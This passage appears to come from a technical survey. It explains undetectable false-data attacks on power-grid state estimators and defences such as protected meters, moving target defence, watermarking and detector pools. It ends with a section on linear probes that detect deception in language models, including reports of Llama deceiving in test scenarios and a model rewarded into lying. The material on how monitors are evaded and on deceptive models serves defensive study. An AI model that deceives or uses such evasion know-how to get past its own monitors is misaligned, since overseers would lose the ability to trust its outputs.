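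Their definition covers both kinds of attack. An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced the same outputs in normal operation:

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Here y is the output, x₁ is the system's actual starting state and u is the attack. On the right-hand side, the attack is zero and x₂ is some other starting state. If such an x₂ exists, nobody who sees only the outputs can tell whether the system was attacked or just started from x₂. For a single set of readings from a linear grid, the definition reduces to the column-space condition.

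A monitor can catch more attacks if it uses a model of how the plant behaves over time. Generators, for example, have momentum, so their rotor angles can't jump. Readings at one moment therefore limit what the readings can be at the next. To get past such a monitor, false data must be consistent at every instant and also change over time as a real grid's readings would. The monitor can also catch many state attacks, because they make the plant move in ways that its known inputs wouldn't produce.

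A state estimator can't catch every attack. An attack is undetectable if the meter readings it produces from a starting state x₁ match those the system would produce without an attack from some starting state x₂. In a linear system, the effects of the starting state and the attack add up, so this is the same as requiring that the attack, starting from x₁ − x₂, would keep every meter reading at exactly zero for all time. The state can still move, but only in ways that no meter shows. Whether it can do so depends on the plant, where the meters are and which parts the attacker can reach. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed an undetectable attack that destabilised a model power system with three generators, and another that stole water from a reservoir in a model water network.

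The water theft combined the two kinds of attack by interfering with the plant and falsifying measurements at the same time. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe two general forms of this combination. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while disturbing the plant. In a covert attack, the attacker works out how the disturbance will affect the readings and subtracts that effect, so the operators see a normal grid.

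These results assume an attacker who knows the system's structure and its complete state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. They show which attacks no monitor could detect. An attacker with an outdated model of the system or access to only a few meters might not be able to carry out any of those attacks.

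## Defending the estimator with protected measurements

False data pass the residual test only if all the readings agree, so an attacker who can't alter some of the readings has fewer ways to pass it. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues built a defence on this within a year of Liu and colleagues' first report. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010), they worked out which readings a control centre would have to protect from tampering so that no false data could stay hidden. Engineers call these readings protected measurements. Deng and colleagues list ways to protect them, from guard patrols and video cameras at the meters to encryption and authentication of the data sent to the control centre.

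### How many meters need protection

Bobba and colleagues proved that, in the linear model, hidden errors are impossible if and only if the control centre protects a set of basic measurements. This is a smallest set of readings that determines the grid's whole state.

The proof follows from the column-space result. A hidden error has the form Hc, where c is the shift in the estimate. The attacker can't change the protected readings, so Hc must be zero for every protected meter. If H_P stands for the rows of H that belong to those meters, the attacker needs a nonzero c with

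H_P c = 0

If the protected readings determine the state, no two states produce the same protected readings, so the only solution is c = 0, which adds nothing to the measurements. If they don't determine it, at least two different states produce the same protected readings, and the attacker can use the difference between those states as c.

The control centre needs at least n readings to determine n unknowns, so it must protect at least n meters. In the three-meter substation, where feeders A and B carry 30 and 20 megawatts and a third meter measures their total, n is 2.

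| Protected meters | False readings that still pass (A, B, total) |
|---|---|
| None | 36, 20, 56 |
| Total | 36, 14, 50 |
| A | 30, 26, 56 |
| Any two of the three | None |

If only the total is protected, an attacker can still shift 6 megawatts from one feeder's reading to the other's, because the sum doesn't change. With two protected meters, the true value of the third follows by addition or subtraction, so any false reading there contradicts the other two.

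Protecting n meters is not enough if they are the wrong ones. Suppose feeder A had a second meter and engineers protected both meters on A. Both would measure the same unknown, so an attacker could still add 6 megawatts to the readings for B and the total.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every false reading will set off the alarm. With B and the total protected, an attacker can falsify only A. At the noise level and threshold used before, an error of 6 megawatts in A usually sets off the alarm, but an error of 2 megawatts does so only 21% of the time because it is hard to tell from noise. The smaller error moves the estimate of A by only 1.3 megawatts. Protection therefore limits the damage an attacker can do without much risk of detection, which was previously unlimited.

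Protecting some meters also helps engineers find the false reading. When A, B and the total read 36, 20 and 50, the residuals alone don't show which reading is wrong. But an engineer who knows that B and the total are protected, and has no reason to think either is broken, can conclude that A is false and should read 30. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) describes a detector that also uses knowledge of which sensors are secure. In simulations, it raised the chance of detection by up to 30% over earlier detectors of its type, at the same false-alarm rate.

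### Choosing meters on a budget

On the 300-bus test grid, full protection means securing about 300 of the 1,122 meters. Control centres were far from that level of protection when Bobba and colleagues published their result. Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, note that grids often sent their readings unencrypted and that meters capable of encryption seemed rare. Much of the later work is therefore about how best to use a smaller budget.

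Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*, proposed a greedy algorithm that chooses meters to protect one at a time. It simulates an attack on each state variable by an attacker who knows the measurement matrix and which meters are protected. It then protects the meter that appears most often in the attacks that need fewer than a chosen number of meters. It repeats this until every simulated attack needs at least that number.

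Kim and Poor describe the results in a review article with Cui, Han and other colleagues (2012). On four test grids, protecting the first 10% of the readings forced an attacker to control only a few more meters. Further protection had a larger effect. With 25% of the readings protected on a 57-bus grid, the attacker needed at least 15 meters, five times as many as with no protection. Cui and colleagues suggest that the first protected readings may add little because the grid's layout is sparse, so protecting one meter helps only the few state variables that it measures.

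The figure of 15 may be too optimistic. Finding the smallest attack is computationally hard, so the simulated attacker used an approximate method that can miss smaller attacks.

When only some meters can be protected, a defender can try to make the easiest attack harder or to raise the average difficulty across all readings. Dán and Sandberg compared these two goals on a 14-bus grid with 54 readings, where the easiest attack required tampering with four meters. An algorithm that aimed at the average protected eight meters without making that attack any harder. Once 13 meters were protected, equal to the number of unknowns, both algorithms had ruled out every hidden error.

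A defender can also secure a substation's remote terminal unit, which protects all the substation's readings at once. On the 14-bus grid, protecting four units gave the same protection as protecting 13 meters. On a 118-bus grid, the better of two algorithms needed 34 units, compared with 117 individual meters.

The choice of substations to protect still matters. Every unprotected substation must be next to a protected one, because otherwise an attacker could shift its voltage angle by altering readings only there and at its neighbours. But Dán and Sandberg found another set of four substations on the 14-bus grid that met this condition and still allowed a hidden error involving eight readings at three substations. On the larger grid, stealthy attacks remained fairly small until protection was almost complete, so they concluded that a control centre facing this kind of intruder should aim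 for complete protection if all its readings matter equally.

If some parts of the grid matter more than others, engineers can protect those first. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, proved that a chosen group of state variables is safe exactly when the protected readings determine that group. They then turned the choice of meters into a problem about paths through the grid. In the linear model, the flow on a line determines the difference in angle between its two ends. Engineers measure all angles relative to one reference bus, so a chain of protected flow meters from that bus to another fixes the other bus's angle. Protecting several buses with the fewest meters means finding the smallest tree of lines that connects them all to the reference bus, with a different protected meter for each line.

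Bi and Zhang tested this on a 57-bus grid with 80 readings and 56 unknown angles. They randomly chose which angles to protect and averaged the results over 50 trials. The last row of the table follows from Bobba and colleagues' theorem.

| Angles to protect | Fewest meters needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
| 9 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 34.6 |
| 29 | 40.7 |
| 49 | 51.8 |
| All 56 | 56 |

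Protecting a single angle takes many meters because the chain has to cross other buses. Those buses become safe too, so each further angle takes fewer additional meters. A control centre can therefore begin with its most important buses and extend the tree later without wasting any meters. The order matters because installation on a large grid can take a long time, and protecting meters in a random order could leave many state variables exposed until late in the process.

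Finding the smallest tree is another NP-hard problem. Bi and Zhang's exact method took about five minutes to protect four angles on a 118-bus grid, and they projected that it would take more than five days on a 300-bus grid. Their approximate method would take under two seconds on the 300-bus grid. On a 57-bus grid, it protected about one meter more than necessary on average.

### Sensors that measure the angle directly

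A control centre can also reduce the number of meters it needs to protect by measuring some of the state variables directly. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the size and angle of the voltage at a bus. Angles from different buses are comparable only if they are measured at the same instant, so PMUs get the time from the Global Positioning System (GPS). According to *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (Anwar and Mahmood, 2014), PMUs take 20 to 60 readings a second, whereas ordinary grid meters are not synchronised and report too rarely to show how the grid is changing from moment to moment.

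An attacker who can't falsify a PMU can't manipulate the estimated angle at its bus. Deng and colleagues report a corresponding version of the theorem, in which a control centre with q secure PMUs has to protect basic measurements only for the other n − q state variables. Bi and Zhang treat a PMU as an extra line from its bus directly to the reference bus. In their seven-bus example, one protected PMU and one protected flow meter are enough to secure a bus two steps from the reference.

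PMUs cost more than ordinary meters, but Cui and colleagues note that they have better security features and usually send their data over encrypted links. These protections don't help if a PMU's clock is wrong. An attacker can cause this by spoofing, which means broadcasting counterfeit GPS signals to the receiver that supplies the PMU's time. The PMU then measures the wave correctly but attaches the wrong time to the measurement.

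*Spoofing GPS Receiver Clock Offset of Phasor Measurement Units* explains that the angle error is proportional to the clock error. On a 60-hertz grid, the voltage completes a 360-degree cycle in about 16,700 microseconds, so a clock error of 30 microseconds shifts the angle by about 0.65 degrees. In *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks*, Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler (2012) tested PMUs and showed that spoofing works on them. A clock error of a few tens of microseconds was enough to push the angle error past the limit set by the relevant standard.

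The practical risk depends on how much the grid relies on PMUs. The US Department of Homeland Security, in an assessment covered by E&E News in *GPS vulnerabilities could open grid to hacks*, judged that the grid had enough redundancy at the time to withstand most GPS disruptions. It warned that spoofing several targets could still cause significant outages, and that growing dependence on PMUs could make the grid more vulnerable. Risbud, Gatsis and Taha (2018) later developed countermeasures in *Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grids to GPS Spoofing*, including a way to identify the most vulnerable PMUs and an algorithm that jointly estimates the grid's state and the effect of the spoofing.

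Until such a countermeasure works reliably, a PMU with an exposed clock shouldn't count as protected. A control centre that had protected exactly n readings, one of them from such a PMU, would have only n − 1 protected readings, and the theorem shows that a hidden error is always possible with so few.

### What the guarantee depends on

Bobba and colleagues' guarantee holds for the linear model. Bi and Zhang argue that their method also works for the nonlinear model if the attacker falsifies only voltage angles. If the attacker also falsifies voltage magnitudes, they say the method may still work but would no longer be guaranteed to find the smallest set of meters to protect.

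The estimator's matrix also has to match the grid's current layout, and a set of meters that determines the state today may not do so after the layout changes. In the substation, protecting the meters for feeder B and the total is enough. But if engineers rerouted all of feeder A's power around the total meter, that meter would read only B. Both protected meters would then measure the same flow, and an attacker could make the estimator report any value for A.

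Perfect protection is probably the assumption that engineers most often fail to meet. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, criticise most earlier work for assuming that some meters can be protected absolutely. In their model, whether an attacker can compromise a meter depends on how much the defender spends on protecting it. This seems closer to real security work, but the defender then has to judge how much effort an attacker would make, and loses the clear answer that the theorem gives.

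Even perfect protection covers only the readings, so it doesn't stop attacks on the plant itself.

### Out of the adversary's reach

A reading is protected only if everything that can change it is secure. An intruder can tamper with the meter or alter its data in transit, so neither guarding the meter nor encrypting the link is enough alone. A PMU can also be exposed through something it depends on, even when the device and the link are both secure. The same condition would apply to any monitor with an adversary, though whether a language model has any readings that the model can't influence is a separate question.

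Extra readings don't meet this condition if the adversary can alter them in the same way as the old ones. Suppose the substation added an identical, unprotected meter beside each of its three. To make feeder A appear to carry 36 megawatts, an attacker would have to falsify four readings instead of two, which might deter someone with limited access. But an attacker who can reach all six meters can still make them all agree. Protecting any two of the original three would make a hidden error impossible, even if the attacker controlled all the others.

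## Defending the estimator by changing the grid or the detector

Protecting enough meters removes the blind spot in the linear model, but it can mean replacing equipment that would otherwise stay in service for decades. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, study a defence that keeps the existing meters. The control centre changes the measurement matrix, which an attacker must know to make false readings agree with each other, so the attacker has to learn it again. This is a form of moving target defence, which changes the system or the detector so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

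### Changing the lines

In the linear model, the power flowing from bus i to bus j is

F = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the voltage angles at the two ends and x is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. If the reactance rises by 10%, the same difference in angle drives about 9% less power, and the entries in H that describe this line shrink in proportion.

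Control centres can make such changes with D-FACTS (distributed flexible AC transmission system) devices, which are small and light enough to hang from a power line. Power companies install them to relieve bottlenecks. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) credits Morrow and colleagues with first proposing to use changes in the lines to expose false data.

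The control centre chooses new reactances, sends them to the devices and calculates the new matrix, H′. Genuine readings fit H′ as well as they used to fit H, so the residual test keeps its false-alarm rate. False data built on the old matrix have the form Hc, and now leave the residual unchanged only if they also have the form H′c′ for some list of numbers c′. Only false data in the overlap of the old and new column spaces therefore stay hidden.

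The defence depends on the attacker not knowing H′. Lakshminarayana and Yau argue that the control centre can encrypt its commands to the devices, because it sends them to only a few places and perhaps once an hour, whereas meters report every few seconds. They cite research finding that an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of intercepted readings to learn enough about the matrix of a 14-bus grid, which would take about 40 minutes to 3 hours at 5 to 10 seconds per set. They assume that the control centre changes the reactances again before the attacker has learned anything useful.

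Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe other defences, in which the control centre picks at random which meters the estimator will use, changes the network addresses of devices, or surrounds the real devices with decoys. Decoys don't disturb the grid, because the control centre can ignore whatever they send, and a single industrial computer can act as more than 200 of them.

### How much a small change reveals

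The three-meter substation, with 30 megawatts on feeder A and 20 on feeder B, shows why changing the matrix isn't enough by itself. Suppose that the control centre alters the substation so that the third meter reads 1.1 megawatts for every megawatt on A, plus the flow on B as before. It now reads 53. An attacker who doesn't know about the change adds 6 to the reading for A and 6 to the third reading, which should have risen by 6.6. The squared length of the residual, leaving out noise, is

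(1.1 × 6 − 6)² / (1.1² + 1² + 1²) = 0.36 / 3.21 = 0.11

The threshold is 3.84. With noise included, the chance of an alarm depends on how much the weights change:

| Change to the third meter | Squared residual without noise | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| A's weight becomes 1.1 | 0.11 | 6% |
| A's weight becomes 1.2 | 0.42 | 10% |
| A's weight becomes 1.5 | 2.12 | 31% |
| A's weight becomes 1.73 | 3.84 | 50% |
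| Only B's weight changes, by any amount | 0 | 5% |

After a 10% change, the false data are detectable in principle, because no state of the altered substation would produce them, but the control centre would almost never detect them from one set of readings. Without noise, the weight would have to rise by about 73%, or fall by about half, to set off the alarm.

Real devices also limit how much a line's reactance can be changed. *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual limit at 20%, while *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (Xu, Higgins and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 50%. In the substation, changing A's weight by 20% would give a 10% chance of catching the false data, and changing it by 50% would give a 31% chance.

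A small change still limits the attacker somewhat, because the mismatch grows with the size of the falsification. With A's weight at 1.1, the chance of an alarm reaches 50% when the attacker adds 35 megawatts to each reading. That is more than feeder A carries, so the limit gives little protection here.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. These false data don't involve feeder B, so they fit the new matrix exactly, however much B's weight changes. Early versions of the defence chose at random which lines to change and by how much, and Lakshminarayana and Yau found that this did not guarantee detection.

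### Completeness and the angle between the old and new spaces

A moving target defence is complete if no false data built on the old matrix can stay fully hidden after the change. The substation can't achieve this with a single change. Its readings form a three-dimensional space, and each column space is a plane through the origin, so the old and new planes always share at least a line. Changing A's weight to 1.1 tilts the plane by 2.6 degrees, but errors along the shared line lie in both planes and stay hidden. These are the errors that raise B and the total equally, so an attacker who added 6 to both of those readings would be as safe as before.

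Two n-dimensional column spaces can avoid sharing a direction only if there are at least 2n meters. According to the survey by Lakshminarayana and colleagues, a grid also needs at least twice as many lines as state variables, and most real grids have fewer. The standard test grids with 14, 57 and 118 buses have 20, 80 and 186 lines, but would need at least 26, 112 and 234.

Completeness guarantees that outdated false data set off the alarm more often than normal data do, but the difference may be small. It therefore doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, which is the share of those false data that the test flags.

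Lakshminarayana and Yau predict the detection rate from the smallest principal angle, which is the smallest angle between any direction in the old column space and any direction in the new one. At 90 degrees, old false data would lie entirely outside the new column space and appear in full in the residual. At zero, the spaces share a direction, so the defence is incomplete.

By that definition, the angle must be zero on the 14-bus grid, which has too few lines for completeness. But *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) reports angles of up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) on that grid, so it must measure the separation differently. The reported angle is still a rough index of how far the matrix has moved, and detection in the paper's simulations rises with it.

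Several changes in a row can expose errors that a single change would leave hidden. In the substation, changing A's weight leaves errors in B and the total hidden, and changing B's weight leaves errors in A and the total hidden. No error belongs to both groups, so an attacker who kept the same falsification through both changes would be detectable, at least in principle, during one of them. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to real grid layouts. On a three-bus grid, each of two published strategies left one direction hidden, and using them in turn left none. On five test grids with up to 118 buses, their sequences reached the best coverage that the layout and the devices allowed. Existing single changes reached it only on the smallest grid, which had six buses.

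Even that best coverage may be poor. Wang and colleagues cite a 48-bus grid with devices on 5 of its 65 lines, where changing the reactances can expose only 10.6% of attacks. Their worked example has no meter noise, so it addresses which attacks are detectable in principle. An attacker who falsified readings only between the changes would avoid the sequence.

### Cost and hiddenness

Control centres normally set the reactances to save money, so any change made for security costs something. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare this cost to an insurance premium, which the power company pays whether or not anyone attacks. In the three-bus example, one strategy raised power losses by 12% over the most economical settings and another by 55%. Wang and colleagues propose using the expensive settings for only a small part of each cycle and then returning to the economical ones.

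An attacker may also notice the change. With A's weight at 1.1, the meters read 30, 20 and 53, where the old matrix predicts a total of 50. An attacker who runs the residual test on those readings with the old matrix has a 41% chance of detecting the change, while the control centre has a 6% chance of detecting the 6-megawatt falsification. The attacker can also repeat the test on every new set of readings.

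Xu and colleagues assume that a careful attacker who got such an alarm would hold off and collect more data. That gives the control centre some time but doesn't expose the attacker. Some researchers therefore want the change to be hidden from the attacker. One way is to choose reactances that leave the power flows as they were. However, Wang and colleagues credit Tian with a proof that a defence can't both stay hidden and expose every attack. The change may not stay hidden anyway, because the flows shift as demand changes.

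### A secret signal in the controls

An attacker can mount a replay attack without knowing H, using only a recording of normal readings. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against these attacks that engineers now call watermarking. The control centre adds a small, secret random signal to the commands it sends to the plant, then checks the readings for the effect that signal should have. Recorded readings fail the check because they show the effect of an earlier signal.

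Suppose the control centre raises or lowers the power on feeder A by 1 megawatt in a random order over 50 readings, half up and half down, while demand stays steady. If the readings are live, the "up" readings should average 2 megawatts more than the "down" readings, give or take about 0.3 because of meter noise. If they are a replayed recording, the difference should be near zero, give or take 0.4. An alarm that goes off when the difference is below 1 megawatt would catch over 99% of replays and almost never go off by mistake. Real demand is less steady, so a real grid would need more readings or larger changes in power.

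The signal keeps the plant from running quite at its best setting, whether or not there is an attack. A weaker signal disturbs the plant less but takes longer to recognise. At half the strength, the control centre would need about four times as many readings for the same confidence.

Watermarking doesn't catch the false data in the earlier examples. Adding 6 megawatts to every live reading for A and for the total raises the "up" and "down" readings equally, so the echo remains. The echo also remains in a covert attack, which removes only the disturbance's effects from live readings. An attacker who learned the secret signal could add the right echo to recorded readings.

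Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a similar scheme for local distribution networks. The electronics that connect sources such as solar panels to the network produce a small voltage signal, and the control centre checks for it in each sensor's readings. The control centre treats a sensor as suspect if its readings lack the signal, so this version can also help locate an attack.

### Detectors that learn from past readings

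Past readings can supply evidence that the residual test does not use, such as whether a jump from 30 to 36 megawatts on feeder A is unusual for the time of day.

Researchers first tried to use this evidence with conventional statistical methods, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020). These methods often missed false data that followed the same distribution as past readings, and some couldn't detect an attacker who replaced the current readings with old ones. Researchers then turned to machine learning, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

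Chen and colleagues trained a neural network classifier on 5,000 labelled sets of normal readings and 5,000 of false data that pass the residual test. Xu and colleagues trained a network only on normal readings. It compresses a run of consecutive readings and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs normal runs well, so a poor reconstruction triggers an alarm. Because the detector uses consecutive readings, it can catch sudden jumps.

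Learned detectors can catch false data that the residual test can't, but they have two weaknesses. The first is false alarms. Nobody can calculate in advance how a neural network will respond to normal readings unlike any in its training data. Xu and colleagues cite a detector that caught 90% of weak attacks only at a false-positive rate of 20%. If it ran once a minute, it would raise nearly 300 false alarms a day.

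Xu and colleagues deal with this by using the two defences in sequence. The learned detector runs all the time, and an alarm triggers a change in the lines. False readings probably won't fit the new matrix, but genuine ones will, so they pass the residual test and the control centre can dismiss the alarm. The detector also estimates what the attacker added, which lets the control centre choose a change that will expose that attack. Changing the lines only after an alarm costs less than changing them every hour. However, false data that the detector misses never reach the second defence, and probes that refer suspicious cases to a language model have the same limitation.

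The other weakness is that attackers can adapt. Attackers who could study a fixed learned detector have since produced false data that pass both it and the residual test. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, none of four standard ways of hardening a single network caught these attacks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) attributes this to the detectors being static, because hardening prepares a network for attacks that resemble earlier ones, while an adaptive attacker designs new ones around the defence. The report recommends applying moving target defence to the detector itself.

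### A changing pool of detectors

Chen and colleagues built such a defence. They make ten copies of a trained network and change each copy's weights slightly at random. They then retrain each copy on false data of a different typical size, and also train some copies on attacks designed to deceive a neural network. The majority verdict of the ten copies decides whether data is flagged as false. If one copy misses false data, another may catch it, because each has learned a somewhat different boundary between normal and false data. The control centre replaces all ten copies from time to time, before an attacker can learn them.

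The pool alone caught up to 94.2% of the false data that the researchers had designed to pass both the residual test and the original network. Changing the lines as well raised this to over 99%. The combination also made each part cheaper:

| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Attacks caught | Time to prepare | Rise in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six trained on deceptive attacks | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
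| Residual test with large line changes (0.4) | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Pool of ten, one trained on deceptive attacks, with small line changes (0.15) | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

Without the pool, small line changes exposed only 2% to 9% of these attacks on three test grids. This fits the substation example, where a small change makes it possible to detect false data, but detection is still rare. The time it takes to prepare a pool needn't leave a gap in the defence, because the control centre knows its next line settings in advance and can train the next pool while the current one is running.

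Chen and colleagues also sum up which type of detector catches which class of attack:

| Detector | Random false readings | False data that pass the residual test | False data that also target a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test | Yes | No | No |
| Single learned detector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Residual test with line changes | Yes | Yes | Only with large changes |
| Single learned detector, hardened | Yes | Yes | Yes if the attacker doesn't adapt, no if the attacker does |
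| Pool of learned detectors | Yes | Yes | Up to 94.2% |
| Pool with line changes | Yes | Yes | Over 99% |

Some entries in this table are generous. The "yes" for line changes in the middle column holds only if the changes are large enough and affect the right lines, and they can fall far short, as Wang and colleagues' figure of 10.6% shows. The table also omits replay attacks, which need a different defence.

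A bigger problem with the last two rows is that Chen and colleagues built their test attacks against the original network, then checked whether the same attacks got past the pool. This measures how well an attack on one detector carries over to others, not what an attacker could do by targeting the pool or the altered grid. The hardened single networks faced attackers who knew their latest settings, so the comparison favours the moving defences. The figure of over 99% applies to attacks built against the original network. All the data were simulated.

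### Attackers who keep up with the changes

Two papers from October 2026 test moving defences against attackers who learn over time. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) addresses a flaw in most methods for choosing line changes, which calculate one best plan for each set of operating conditions. When similar conditions recur, the grid returns to similar settings, and an attacker can reuse what they learned before. Xiao and Weng trained a generative model to propose five good plans for the same conditions, so that the control centre can choose one at random.

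They first tested seven methods against false data built on the matrix from before the change. On a 118-bus grid, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the residual test caught between 78% and 99% of the attacks. These rates are much higher than in the substation example, partly because most of the attacks moved the estimated state by a sizeable fraction of its normal range. Smaller attacks would be harder to detect.

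Xiao and Weng then gave the attacker readings from after the changes. Detection fell as the attacker collected more readings. It fell fastest when the control centre used a single best plan for each situation, and more slowly when it had several plans but always chose the one with the highest score. Detection held up best when the centre chose at random. This order makes sense, since readings from many different settings don't give the attacker a clear picture of any one matrix. Xiao and Weng haven't yet tested an attacker who recognises when an old configuration has returned, which they name as future work.

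Random choice didn't have to be expensive. Plans from Xiao and Weng's model added about $1,700 an hour to the simulated grid's operating cost, compared with about $5,300 for Lakshminarayana and Yau's method. They also took under a second to produce, compared with about 20 seconds.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the labels on sensor readings and leaves the power lines unchanged. Phasor measurement units send their data to a collection point, which swaps the labels identifying each reading's sensor before passing the data on. The control centre restores the right order, either with a secret key shared with the collection point or by matching the data to predictions of what each sensor should read. An attacker who falsifies readings while the labels are shuffled will mostly hit the wrong sensors, so the errors are no longer consistent with one another. With every label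 shuffled on a 14-bus grid, only 6% of the false readings reached their intended targets. Every few seconds, a learning algorithm chooses how many labels to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore them.

Haider and colleagues trained a second algorithm to attack the first. It was given the share of labels the defender had just shuffled and how much of the restoring relied on the key, but not the new order. On each of three test grids, fewer than 2.6% of its false readings stayed hidden. This measure is lenient to the defender because it counts a false reading as hidden only if it reaches its target and escapes detection, so one that lands unnoticed on the wrong sensor counts as exposed.

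The attacker still did damage, raising the error in the estimate to as much as 2.6 times its level against attackers who didn't adapt. The defence was much better at detecting false data than at keeping the estimate accurate. In a test with one physical sensor and 18 simulated ones, connected in real time to a simulated 118-bus grid, the detection rate rose to 83.2% by the end of the session, compared with over 90% in the simulations.

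The scheme depends on the key staying secret, just as a protected measurement depends on its meter staying secure. When Haider and colleagues assumed that the key had leaked and that the defence shuffled only a fifth of the labels, 46% of the false readings stayed hidden, compared with 31% without shuffling. This happened because the control centre put false readings back where the attacker wanted them when it tried to restore the original order.

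## How activation monitors detect deception and how often they succeed

Engineers can calculate a power grid's measurement matrix from the layout and electrical properties of its lines, but nobody has a comparable table showing which activations a lie should produce in a language model, so researchers fit their detectors to examples. Published results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from which examples researchers use and how they measure the detectors' performance.

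### From activations to an alarm

A linear probe for deception reads the activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers, h, for each token, usually a few thousand numbers long. Researchers use labelled examples to find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score

s = w·h + b

is high for deceptive text and low for honest text. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations. The usual method is logistic regression, which makes the average of

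log(1 + e^(−ys))

as small as possible over the training examples, where y is 1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A score with the right sign adds little to this average, and a large score with the wrong sign adds a lot. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes, also includes a simpler method. It subtracts the average activations for honest text from the average for deceptive text and uses the difference as w.

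Suppose that a model had only two activations per token, which averaged 3 and 2 on deceptive text and 1 and 3 on honest text. The simpler method gives w = (2, −1). With b at −1.5, the deceptive average scores 2.5 and the honest average scores −2.5. A new answer of four tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Activations | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 − 2 − 1.5 | −1.5 |
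| 2 | 3, 1 | 6 − 1 − 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 8 − 3 − 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 4 − 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 |

The answer's score is the average, 1.5. Individual tokens vary a lot, and averaging stops one odd token from deciding the result.

Researchers set the threshold from harmless text. They often use Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and replies, and choose the score that only 1% of the replies exceed. If that score were 1.2, the monitor would flag the answer in the table. But the 1% rate holds only for text that resembles Alpaca, and a probe may give higher scores to honest answers on more sensitive subjects.

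### An early success and a correction

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) summarises how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe like this for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on simple data and tested it in more realistic situations where Llama gave deceptive answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a later paper on probes for truth, reports that the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

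Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the level that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using the answers' average scores instead, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, even though the probe and its ranking of the answers had not changed.

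Apollo Research lists other weaknesses. The probe sometimes reacted when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. It also scored unrelated Alpaca replies lower than honest answers in the deception tests, which suggests that it partly detected the topic of deception. GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, did about as well as the best probes. In these tests Llama deceived people within a scenario, and Apollo Research does not describe any attempt by the model to evade the probe.

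A probe trained only on honest conversations may learn to track the answer a model gives instead of the true answer, because the two are the same when the model is honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that such probes had AUROCs near zero when the model deceived, meaning that they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. The truth could still be read from the same layer, where probes trained on a mix of honest and deceptive conversations reached an AUROC of 1, even for a model that had learned to deceive because training rewarded it.

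### Reading more of the model, and asking it a question

A linear probe that reads one layer can miss information in other layers or in how tokens relate to one another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared four probe designs, each reading six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The last column of the table gives the number of adjustable values in each probe for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba.

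| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it reaches a score | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | The last one | Averages six linear probes, one per layer | 25,000 |
| MLP ensemble | The last one | Averages six small neural networks, one per layer | 6.3 million |
| EFC | The last user message and reply | Combines the layers, then uses the average activations and how they vary together | 3.2 million |
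| Axial | The last user message and reply | Runs a small transformer that compares tokens with each other, then layers | 7.3 million |

Researchers can also add a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and read the activations at the model's reply, so that the same decision occurs at the same place in every transcript. One of Apollo Research's probes used the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in. It separated deceptive answers from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

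Hollinsworth and colleagues fill in both possible answers to the question of whether the model was truthful, then subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". If the model lied, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, and if it was honest, the reverse is true. For example, on a scale where 0 is true and 1 is false, "Yes" might score 0.6 and "No" 0.2 after a lie on a dull subject, while "Yes" might score 0.7 and "No" 0.9 after an honest answer on a suspicious-sounding subject. Judged by the "Yes" scores alone, the honest answer looks more deceptive. The differences, 0.4 for the lie and −0.2 for the honest answer, give the correct ranking because subtraction removes whatever the subject adds to both scores.

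### Models trained to lie

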